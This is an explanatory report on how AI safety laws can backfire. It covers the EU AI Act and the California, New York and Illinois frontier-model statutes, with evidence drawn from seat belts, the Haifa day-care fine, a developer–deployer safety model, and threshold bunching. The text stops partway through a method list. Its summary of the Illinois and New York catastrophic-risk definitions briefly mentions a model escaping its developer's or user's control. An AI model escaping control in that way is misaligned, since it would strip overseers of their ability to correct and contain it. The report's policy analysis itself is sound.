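# Unintended consequences of AI safety regulation and how to detect them

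## What an unintended consequence is, and which AI rules could have one

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, orders and official standards that governments use to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and software agents. These rules generally require companies to assess risks, publish their findings and report serious incidents. They can also change behaviour in ways that regulators did not intend. A company can redesign a product so that it falls just outside a law, move the work to a country without one, or stop looking hard for dangers that it would then have to report. Some of these changes would make the technology less safe than intended, and a few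 could make it less safe than it would be with no rule at all.

Researchers have measured such effects for decades in road safety, pollution control and other fields. AI rules have almost no track record. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start in January 2027. This report therefore relies on the older cases for much of its argument.

### Side effects, backfires and what the designers expected

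An unintended consequence, or side effect, of a rule is an effect that the rule's designers did not intend. It can be harmful or helpful. For instance, a duty to log incidents for a regulator might also help a company's own engineers understand what goes wrong. A backfire is a narrower kind of unintended consequence, in which the thing the designers wanted to improve ends up worse than it would have been without the rule. A car-safety rule that makes cars more expensive has a side effect, but it backfires only if it increases road deaths.

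The word "unintended" covers both bad effects that designers foresee and accept for the sake of the good ones, and bad effects that they don't foresee. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Its intended effect, given in the opening findings, is more transparency, because the legislature found that some AI developers publish too little about their safety practices or publish it inconsistently. The same Act lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. The legislators plainly knew that readers would lose some information, and they accepted that loss but limited it.

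Under the Act, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A third possible consequence is that a cautious company responds by writing a vaguer framework. The legislators may have expected this, since the Act calls for detail in the framework, but its text does not settle the question.

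Whether a rule's designers foresaw a harmful effect matters because it changes the response. If they foresaw and accepted it, one can argue about whether the trade-off was a good one, but if they didn't, they misjudged how people would react and the rule may need repair. Recollection is a poor guide to what they expected. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) with a rider who falls off a horse and says he was simply dismounting. Someone therefore has to write down the expected effects before the rule starts.

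Merton's article is the usual starting point for the subject, mainly because of its list of reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions will do. There are five:

1. Ignorance: the knowledge does not exist yet. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe refrigerant could not have known about the ozone layer.
2. Error, above all the assumption that what worked before will work again. An inspector who approves an AI model once, as one approves a bridge, has overlooked that the company will change the model next month.
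3. What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest": people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the rest. A government that guarantees every bank deposit to stop a panic may give no thought to the risks that the banks will take afterwards.
4. Basic values: people act because they think the act is right, whatever follows. Merton's case, which he took from Max Weber, was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth and so wore away the asceticism behind it.
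5. Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes behaviour and so falsifies itself. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which then slowed the process Marx had predicted.

Merton wrote of "unanticipated" effects, so his subject is a little narrower than side effects in general, which include drawbacks that designers foresee and accept. He also warned against assuming that an unforeseen effect must be undesirable. For someone who wants to detect side effects, the first two causes on his list, ignorance and error, are the most promising because better information can correct them, though it does much less about the fourth.

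### Seat belts and the missing comparison

A rule's effect is the difference between what happened with the rule and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Many disputes about side effects are disputes about that estimate, as the argument over seat belts shows.

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, asked how drivers responded. On his view, drivers trade risk against other things, such as arriving sooner. If a crash becomes less likely to kill them, they drive fast more often. This leads to more crashes, and the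 required features don't protect pedestrians and cyclists.

Peltzman thought the evidence fitted this account, and that regulation had prevented some deaths among occupants but led to about as many additional deaths among people outside the cars. His most confident conclusion, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

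The safety rules should be judged against the cars that would have been sold without them, not against the cars of 1965. Car makers would have sold some of these features anyway to buyers who wanted them, so the rules deserve credit or blame only for the protection they added beyond that. Peltzman framed the question this way, but the weak spot was his estimate. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) described the method as working from trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables. The result therefore depends on how well those trends predict deaths in a world without the rules. Robertson also noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from belts and from the federal design standards.

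A better test became possible when states began requiring people to wear seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected yearly figures for the 50 states and other US jurisdictions, including how many people buckled up. Nearly every state adopted a belt law between 1983 and 1997, but not all at the same time. In any given year, the states still without a law therefore serve as a comparison group, giving an idea of what would have happened on the roads of the other states without one.

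The test for riskier driving is neat. A belt does nothing for a pedestrian. If belted drivers take more risks, then, as Cohen and Einav set out, deaths among people outside the cars should go up where belt use goes up. They found no significant support for this. They did find that belt use reduces traffic deaths overall, though by significantly less than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, had estimated. (The estimate has to allow for the possibility that people buckle up more where the roads are more dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are. Theirs does.)

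*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the belt laws were associated with a 4 to 6 percent fall in deaths among vehicle occupants. The paper reproduces the original estimates, then adds data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Its updated estimate is a fall of 5 to 9 percent under "primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists the replication as successful.

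The later findings make it look unlikely that riskier driving cancels the whole benefit of safety rules. If protection leads drivers to take more risks, as Peltzman proposed, belt laws should have that effect at least as much as padded panels do, yet tests with better data and a proper comparison group found no significant increase in risk-taking. These findings do not strictly refute Peltzman, who studied rules on how to build cars rather than laws on wearing belts. The tests could also have missed a small increase, because state-level figures are noisy.

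### Direct effect minus offset

The whole dispute fits into one line:

net effect = direct effect − offset

The direct effect is what the rule would achieve if people complied with it but otherwise behaved as before. The offset is the part of that gain lost because people react to the rule. Suppose that 1,000 people died on a state's roads in the year before a seat-belt law. This pre-law figure is the baseline. Traffic then grows, and without the law there would have been 1,050 deaths the next year. Belts prevent 100 of these, but some drivers speed up and cause 30 others. The count for the year is 1,050 − 100 + 30 = 980, and the net effect is 100 − 30 = 70 lives saved.

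Someone who only compares the two years will see deaths fall from 1,000 to 980 and credit the law with saving 20 lives, when it saved 70. If traffic had grown faster and 1,100 people would have died without the law, saving 70 of them would still have left 1,030 deaths, and a newspaper could truthfully report that deaths rose after the law came in.

The size of the offset determines whether the law works. At 30 it works, though less well than its designers hoped if they forgot about driver behaviour. At 100 it achieves nothing, which is roughly Peltzman's claim, and above 100 it backfires. Evidence that an offset exists is therefore not enough to show a backfire, although people often treat it as if it were. Showing a backfire requires numbers for both the offset and the direct effect, in the same units.

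The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The 100 people the belts save are all inside cars, while some of the 30 may be on foot. One could reasonably object that the rule is unfair, but it has not backfired if its net effect is positive.

### Why "it will backfire" deserves some suspicion

It is easy to predict that a reform will backfire, and people have predicted it of many reforms. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman reviewed two centuries of objections to the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and kept finding the same three arguments, which he called perversity, futility and jeopardy. Perversity means that the reform will produce the opposite of what it aims at, futility that it will change nothing, and jeopardy that it will endanger something valuable that society has already won. In the terms used above, perversity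 is an offset larger than the direct effect, and futility is an offset about equal to it, which is what Peltzman concluded about cars.

Hirschman did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire. But if opponents of a law would say that it must backfire whether or not it will, their saying so is very weak evidence. A specific account of who will react, in what way, and by how much would be better evidence, but the stock argument usually leaves this out. Hirschman added that reformers have stock arguments too, such as the claim that disaster is certain unless we act at once. Both kinds of argument are common in debates about AI.

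*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with later assessments of the same rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, and the other 7 were in neither group. Forecasters therefore overestimated costs twice as often as they underestimated them, but about a quarter of the rules still cost more than predicted.

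Forecasters overestimated costs partly because the rules reduced emissions by less than they had assumed, which also made the rules less expensive. The benefits were probably smaller than promised as well. Harrington and colleagues traced these errors in predicted reductions to trouble establishing the baseline and to companies that did not fully comply. Where forecasters overestimated the cost of each unit of reduction, an important factor seems to have been unexpected new technology, especially under rules that gave firms an economic incentive and let them choose how to comply.

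Costs differ from side effects, and we can't infer from 25 pollution and workplace rules how often predictions about AI rules will fail. Still, any forecast of an AI law's effects depends on the same three unknowns: the baseline, the degree of compliance, and what engineers will invent in the meantime. The last is unusually uncertain in AI. This uncertainty is a reason to discount both confident predictions of harm and a legislature's own account of the good its law will do.

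### The AI rules as they stand in December 2026

The three American state laws follow a common template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier" models, which the New York and Illinois statutes define by a compute threshold, the amount of calculation used in training above which legal duties apply, set at 10^26 operations. A developer is a company that trains such a model, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

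The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. New York uses nearly the same words. If all goes well, such events will be extremely rare with or without the law. Researchers therefore can't evaluate a frontier-AI law, or spot a backfire, by counting these events the way Cohen and Einav could count thousands of road deaths. They will have to use proxy measures, which are easier to count and stand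 in for the risk itself.

It is also hard to know what companies would have done without the law. New York's legislators wrote in the Act that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks as an industry practice, so a framework on a company's website in 2027 is not necessarily an effect of the law. As with the car makers of the 1960s, only what the law adds counts as its effect. That might include more consistent documents, documents from companies that would have published nothing, or a promise that a company would otherwise have quietly dropped. Measurements from 2026 will not provide a clean baseline for New York and Illinois either, because companies that operate nationally have been under California's law since January.

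California's law, SB 53, combines public safety disclosures, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois's law is the first of the three to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audit duty and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028.

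The United States has no comparable federal statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly states that it creates no compulsory licensing or approval of new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. It instead sets up a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 pressed states not to legislate against national policy, and in June 2026 two members of Congress circulated a draft that would turn the three-state regime into federal law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes both, and credits the December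 order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas.

The EU's AI Act is by far the broadest of these rules. It covers developers of general-purpose models and deployers, the companies that adapt or use AI for a particular purpose such as hiring or lending. Its duties take effect in stages, and the EU has changed some of the dates. The rules for "high-risk" uses were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers.

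| Rule | Timetable | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses since February 2025; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk uses from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of general-purpose models; suppliers and deployers of AI for listed purposes | Documentation for general-purpose models, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful; risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses |
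| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for large ones | Published safety framework and risk assessments; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same two tiers | Published framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement filed with the state |
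| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The same two tiers | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| US executive order | Signed 2 June 2026 | Developers of "covered frontier models" who choose to take part | Nothing compulsory; early government access for up to 30 days before wider release |

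## Weak rules that let someone else do less

Several of the laws in the table above require things that the largest developers were already doing, such as publishing a safety framework. Such a rule may make other companies catch up, but it can also reduce the effort of those that already meet it. People sometimes make an effort because nobody has told them how much is enough, and they may do less once a rule sets that level or makes someone else responsible. The offset is the voluntary effort that the rule displaces. A weak rule has only a small direct effect, so even a small offset can outweigh it.

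### The day-care fine

A well-known experiment tested this in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. The contract with parents gave the opening hours but did not mention what would happen if they came late, and in practice a teacher waited with the child. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, first counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres, picked at random, put up a notice saying that parents who came ten or more minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The other four had no fine and served as the comparison group. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted late arrivals for another four weeks.

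Average late arrivals per centre per week were as follows:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After its removal (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine and fell slightly where there was none. It also stayed high after the fine had gone.

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were late too often. It might have told them to take their child elsewhere, so they were rarely late. The fine suggested that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter cost. This would explain why lateness climbed over several weeks, as parents came late more often and found that nothing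 else happened. It would also explain why removing the fine did not help, because parents still had no reason to expect anything worse. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe a more familiar reading, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy.

Ten day-care centres are a small sample, and Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works like this. They expect that a very large fine would have stopped lateness. A French city later fined late parents and did not get the same result. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The different result fits the information account rather well, since those parents had no reason to think that a small charge was the worst they faced.

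The risk that AI rules will make companies less careful is greatest where the penalty is small, definite and apparently final. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. This might reassure a company that had feared less certain but worse consequences. The company would still be unwise to relax much if a serious accident could lead to lawsuits and drive away customers.

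### A floor for one company out of two

AI products usually pass through at least two companies, so a rule that binds one can also change what the other does. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, gives an example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026). A software firm takes a general-purpose model from a large developer and adapts it to summarise doctors' notes. The developer can spend money on safer training and general safeguards, and the software firm can spend it on clinical tests and error monitoring. If the law holds only the software firm to a safety standard, the developer may leave more of the safety work to that firm. Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

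Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turned this worry into a mathematical model, and Laufer and colleagues published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer builds in an amount s₀, and the deployer raises it to s₁, the safety of the finished product. Buyers pay r for each unit of s₁, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. The two profits are:

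developer's profit = δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ say how expensive safety work is for each company. Because the effort is squared, each further improvement costs more than the one before. The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
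3. The developer chooses s₀, or pulls out.
4. The deployer chooses s₁, or pulls out.
5. Buyers pay and the companies split the money. If either has pulled out, both get nothing.

The developer can foresee how the deployer will respond, so we solve the game backwards from the last move. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the developer's share is fixed at one half. With no rule, each unit of safety the deployer adds earns it 0.5, while its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added. It therefore stops at 0.25, whatever the developer has supplied. The developer knows this, does the same calculation and also supplies 0.25. The product's total safety is 0.5, and each company makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

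Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer, and only the deployer, to bring the product to at least 0.49. The companies were already above that level, but the rule lets the developer supply nothing. The deployer then has to do all the work, which costs 0.49² = 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes 0.0049, which is still better than pulling out. The developer also collects 0.245 but spends nothing, so it makes more than the 0.1875 it made before. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

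Other floors give different results in the same example:

| Floor | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the deployer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
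| 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The developer earns 0.1875 by investing and half the floor by supplying nothing, so it stops investing only if the floor is above 0.375. Below that, the rule has no effect. A floor just above 0.375 does the most harm, lowering safety by a quarter. From there up to 0.5 a stricter floor does less harm, and above 0.5 the product is safer than it would have been without the rule.

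Laufer and colleagues call a floor "weak" if it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, and they prove that only a weak floor can backfire. Legislators who write current industry practice into law, slightly weakened to avoid complaints, would set a floor in the harmful range.

The last two rows of the table give the same level of safety but divide the money differently. With a floor of 1 on the deployer alone, the developer supplies just enough to keep the deployer from pulling out, and the deployer makes nothing. With floors on both, each makes 0.25, which is more than either made without any rule.

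The developer and the deployer can both gain from having fewer choices. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that the work brings in, so both do too little. They might promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would do better by stopping at 0.25. The developer knows that, so the promise is worthless unless a law enforces it. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation in this case as a commitment device, and suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly ask for regulation.

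### Beyond the single example

The developer's complete withdrawal depends on fixing its share at one half. In their own proof, Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the share once they know the rule. If the companies maximise their joint profit, a floor of 0.49 leads them to give the developer about 88 percent of the revenue, and the developer supplies 0.245, half the floor. Bargaining therefore restores most of the developer's effort, but the product still ends up at 0.49, so the rule still backfires. According to the 2025 paper, simulations with other common ways of bargaining lead to the same conclusion.

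Under the general theorem, with squared costs like these, there is always some floor on the deployer that makes the product less safe, unless one company gets all the revenue. This floor is below the level of safety that the companies would reach without it. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended the result to products in which the companies invest in both safety and performance. It holds if work on one makes the other cheaper or doesn't affect its cost, and also if it makes the other more expensive, up to a limit that they specify.

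The harmful range varies in width. If the developer in the example above gets only a fifth of the revenue, it saves little by withdrawing, so it withdraws only if the floor exceeds 0.45. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this model. In the example, the deployer adds 0.25 regardless, so making the developer supply 0.3 instead of 0.25 raises the product's total to 0.55.

### What the model leaves out

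The theorem proves that a harmful floor exists, but not that any legislature has chosen one or is likely to. Laufer and colleagues caution that their numerical examples are illustrations and that the range of harmful floors can be narrow. In his article, Laufer writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

The three state laws would be poor examples of this effect in any case, because they mainly require transparency from developers, whereas the effect in the model depends on a minimum level of safety imposed mostly on deployers. The EU's AI Act regulates both developers and deployers. A law that set standards for AI in medicine or hiring, but none for the companies that train the AI, would fit the model much better.

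The example also has only one developer and one deployer. Under the 0.49 floor, the deployer's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.005. A real software firm in that position would look for another supplier, and a rival developer could win its business by offering a safer model. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research, but it seems likely to weaken the effect wherever deployers can switch easily. A developer that sells the same model to many industries also has less to gain from cutting safety. If only hospitals have to meet a floor, cutting safety would make the model worth less to banks and law firms, whose own suppliers would not have to make up for the lost safety.

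In the model, the deployer either meets the floor or pulls out, and never cheats. If deployers can cheat and the developer knows it, the developer has less reason to cut its own safety effort, because it can no longer count on them to do the work. If the developer wrongly believes that they will comply, it cuts its effort and nothing replaces it, which is worse than any result in the table.

The model also assumes that everyone can measure safety, and that a unit of safety from the deployer is as good as one from the developer. Laufer acknowledges that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If the law requires deployers to run tests that miss those weaknesses, a deployer can pass with a product that is less safe than its score suggests, and the true loss is larger than the paper's model predicts. The June 2025 revision also notes evidence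 that adapting an AI model to improve its performance can undo some of the developer's safety work, which the paper's model does not account for.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that buyers pay for safety, so companies provide some of it without a law. If they provided none, a weak floor would have nothing to displace and could not backfire. People who think voluntary safety work is mostly for show therefore have little reason to worry about this effect. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, seems close to that view. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argues that AI companies have broken voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety to release products sooner, and that a minimum standard relieves the pressure to do so. Here the minimum standard again acts as a commitment device, but between competitors.

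### What would show it happening

Nobody has yet measured this effect in AI. If it occurred, a rule on deployers would lead to three changes at about the same time: developers' models would become less safe as delivered, deployers would do more safety work, and finished products that used to exceed the standard would drop to it. Any one of these changes alone is weak evidence of the effect. For example, deployers will do more safety work under almost any rule that binds them, which is usually the rule's purpose.

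The most useful data would be results from the same safety tests, run on each version of the developer's model before the deployer adds any filters or instructions, starting with versions from well before the rule was announced. Testers would also need to run them on the finished products. Spending is a less reliable guide, since a developer might spend less because it has found a cheaper way to do the same job, but it can help show which work has stopped. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives outside safety audits as an example of work a developer might cut back. Contracts would also be informative if developers start using them to make customers responsible for checks the developers used to do themselves.

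A comparison group is harder to find here than it was for seat belts, because a developer often sells the same model everywhere. Researchers could instead compare developers that earn most of their revenue from regulated deployers with those that earn little from them. If the theoretical model is right, safety should decline mainly at companies with many regulated customers, and less where those customers can easily switch suppliers. A similar decline at all developers would suggest another cause, such as a rush to release products.

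### A first step or a false reassurance

Laufer and colleagues consider a single rule at a single moment, but much of the dispute over weak AI rules is about whether a modest law makes a stronger one more likely later.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and judges weaker rules largely by whether they help to bring that about. A modest law can set up monitoring of who is able to build such systems, which governments need in order to enforce a ban. If companies have to publish their safety tests and the law protects whistleblowers, the public is more likely to learn of alarming behaviour in time to act on it. Passing one law might also make politicians more willing to pass another. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* similarly argues for rewarding companies instead of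 compelling them, because incentives are more realistic in today's politics and can prepare the way for stronger rules.

Dickens admits that the evidence for the political argument is poor. The most rigorous relevant research Dickens could find was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Historical cases are also hard to interpret, because growing public concern could produce a weak law and then a strong one even if the first did nothing to help the second. For example, the Illinois law came after California's and added a yearly independent audit, which is consistent with the political argument but also with legislators simply having become more worried in the meantime.

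Dickens uses "regulation fatigue" for the opposite fear, that once a law exists, politicians can answer any demand for a better one by pointing to it. The evidence for this seems no clearer to Dickens, who also mentions the risk of toothless safety frameworks. Dickens finds it hard to believe that companies would do the right thing unprompted, and so doubts that laws prevent them from regulating themselves more sensibly. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better. Campaigning for weak rules can take time away from campaigning for strong ones, but a public statement in favour of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act takes little away from that work, since no stronger bill was competing with either.

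An earlier forum post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, is more pessimistic and mainly about heavy regulation. In the most relevant of its short fictional stories, Alice works on a company's safety team and is worried about a new model's capabilities, which nobody has fully explored. But the regulator will not approve the model until it gets better at recognising faces with tattoos or piercings. Alice's manager agrees that this hardly matters, but because the law requires it, Alice must work only on that or lose the job. The company employs as many safety staff as before, but they spend their time on the wrong problem.

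This is displacement inside one company instead of between two, and it shows that a rule can be strict about one danger and weak about another. But it is weak evidence. The post describes its stories as archetypes rather than predictions, and supports this one mainly by referring to the ethics boards that approve research on human subjects and to experts' disagreement about what AI safety requires. If experts disagree that much, a detailed rule may well focus on the wrong thing, but a company's own safety team may well do so too.

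Neither side has good evidence about politics, so it makes more sense to ask what a particular weak rule would displace. A duty to disclose test results or report incidents doesn't change who does the safety work, and it gives legislators information they can base a stronger law on. A low safety standard for deployers alone is a worse first step, because it gives developers a reason to leave deployers the work that developers now do themselves. Repealing the standard later might not undo the harm. When day-care centers in Haifa introduced a fine for late pickup, more parents came late, and they were still doing so four weeks after the fine was removed.

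## Designing to the threshold or to the test

The day-care centres in Haifa fined parents who came ten or more minutes late, so a parent who came nine minutes late paid nothing. Safety and labour laws often have a similar threshold, usually because legislators want to spare small companies or minor cases. A company just past the threshold can escape a whole set of duties by making a small change. If many companies do this, cases cluster just on the side with fewer duties, which economists call bunching.

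A developer's incentive to stay under a threshold depends on how far above it the developer planned to go. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law imposes duties costing $2 million on any AI model whose training takes more than 100 units of computation, and that each unit is worth $200,000 to the developer. A developer that planned to use 105 units gives up $1 million by stopping at 100 and saves $2 million, so it stops. A developer that planned to use 300 would give up $40 million, so it complies with the duties instead. The break-even point is 110 units, so developers that planned to use between 100 and 110 stop at 100. This leaves a cluster of models at 100 and a gap just above it. If the duties grew gradually with the amount of computation, developers would have no reason to stop at one particular point.

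### Forty-nine employees

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes much more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. Many more firms had 49 employees than had 50, a pattern that did not appear in the United States.

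To estimate a cost from the bulge, Garicano and colleagues used a power law. When the number of firms is plotted against their size, with both axes logarithmic, the points normally fall along a straight line. In France the line breaks at 50 employees and continues at a lower level. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would explain the pile of firms at 49 and the gap above it, but not why there are fewer firms than expected at every larger size. That suggests a cost for each additional employee, which Garicano and colleagues put at the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly through unemployment, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

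The number of employees in these records came from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated it from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate because mistakes in them lead to heavy fines. In the payroll data, the spike at 49 disappeared. Firms with 50 people on the payroll tended to leave out one, firms with 51 two, and so on, so that they declared 49. The share of firms that under-reported their staff jumped from about 50 to about 70 percent at the threshold. Under-reporting seems to have worked, since the proportion of firms with a works council rose from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49.

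Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. The jump at 50 was less clear, but they report that their cost estimate barely changed because it depends much more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. They also note that the payroll figures for full-time staff omit almost a quarter of jobs. The size of the economic loss is therefore still disputed, and 3.4 percent of GDP looks high for rules that many firms seem to have avoided on paper.

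The right way to repair such a law depends on this distinction. If firms really stop hiring at 49, the country loses some growth, and a gentler threshold might help. If they only declare 49, their employees lose rights that the law gives them, and the remedy is to check the numbers. Declared figures alone can't show which is happening. AI regulators could face the same problem, because they will mostly rely on the company that trained a model to report how much computation it used.

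### Heavier cars in Japan

Japanese car makers added weight to some cars to get easier fuel-economy targets. Japan sets these targets by weight so that makers of large cars can meet them, and the targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the standard that applied until 2010, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre. At 1,520 kilograms the target dropped to 10.5. A maker has to meet the average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step lowered the average it had to meet.

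Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2018, examined every version of every new car on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They found that about 10 percent of these versions had become heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Some of their results for the old standard are as follows:

| Weight at which the target drops | Target before and after (km per litre) | Versions found there, compared with the number expected | Average weight added |
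|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg | 16 → 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 → 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 → 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 → 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the harm at about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars, or about $1 billion a year. They counted versions of cars rather than sales, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

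Two further observations are hard to attribute to anything but the rule. First, when the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps. Second, ordinary cars changed differently from kei cars, the smallest Japanese cars, whose new targets hardly varied with weight. A subsidy introduced at the same time rewarded individual models that met the new standard. Most ordinary cars that qualified had gained weight as well as fuel economy, while most kei cars that qualified had become slightly lighter.

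Japan's standards may still have saved more fuel than the added weight used. Ito and Sallee also found that, when companies cannot trade compliance with each other, weight-based targets can spread the cost of compliance more evenly than a single target for all cars.

### How to measure a pile-up

Ito and Sallee compared the number of cars at each step with an estimate of how many would have been there without the steps. Their method, which economists had developed for studying income tax, works like this:

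1. Sort the cases into narrow bins. For the Japanese cars, each bin was 10 kilograms wide.
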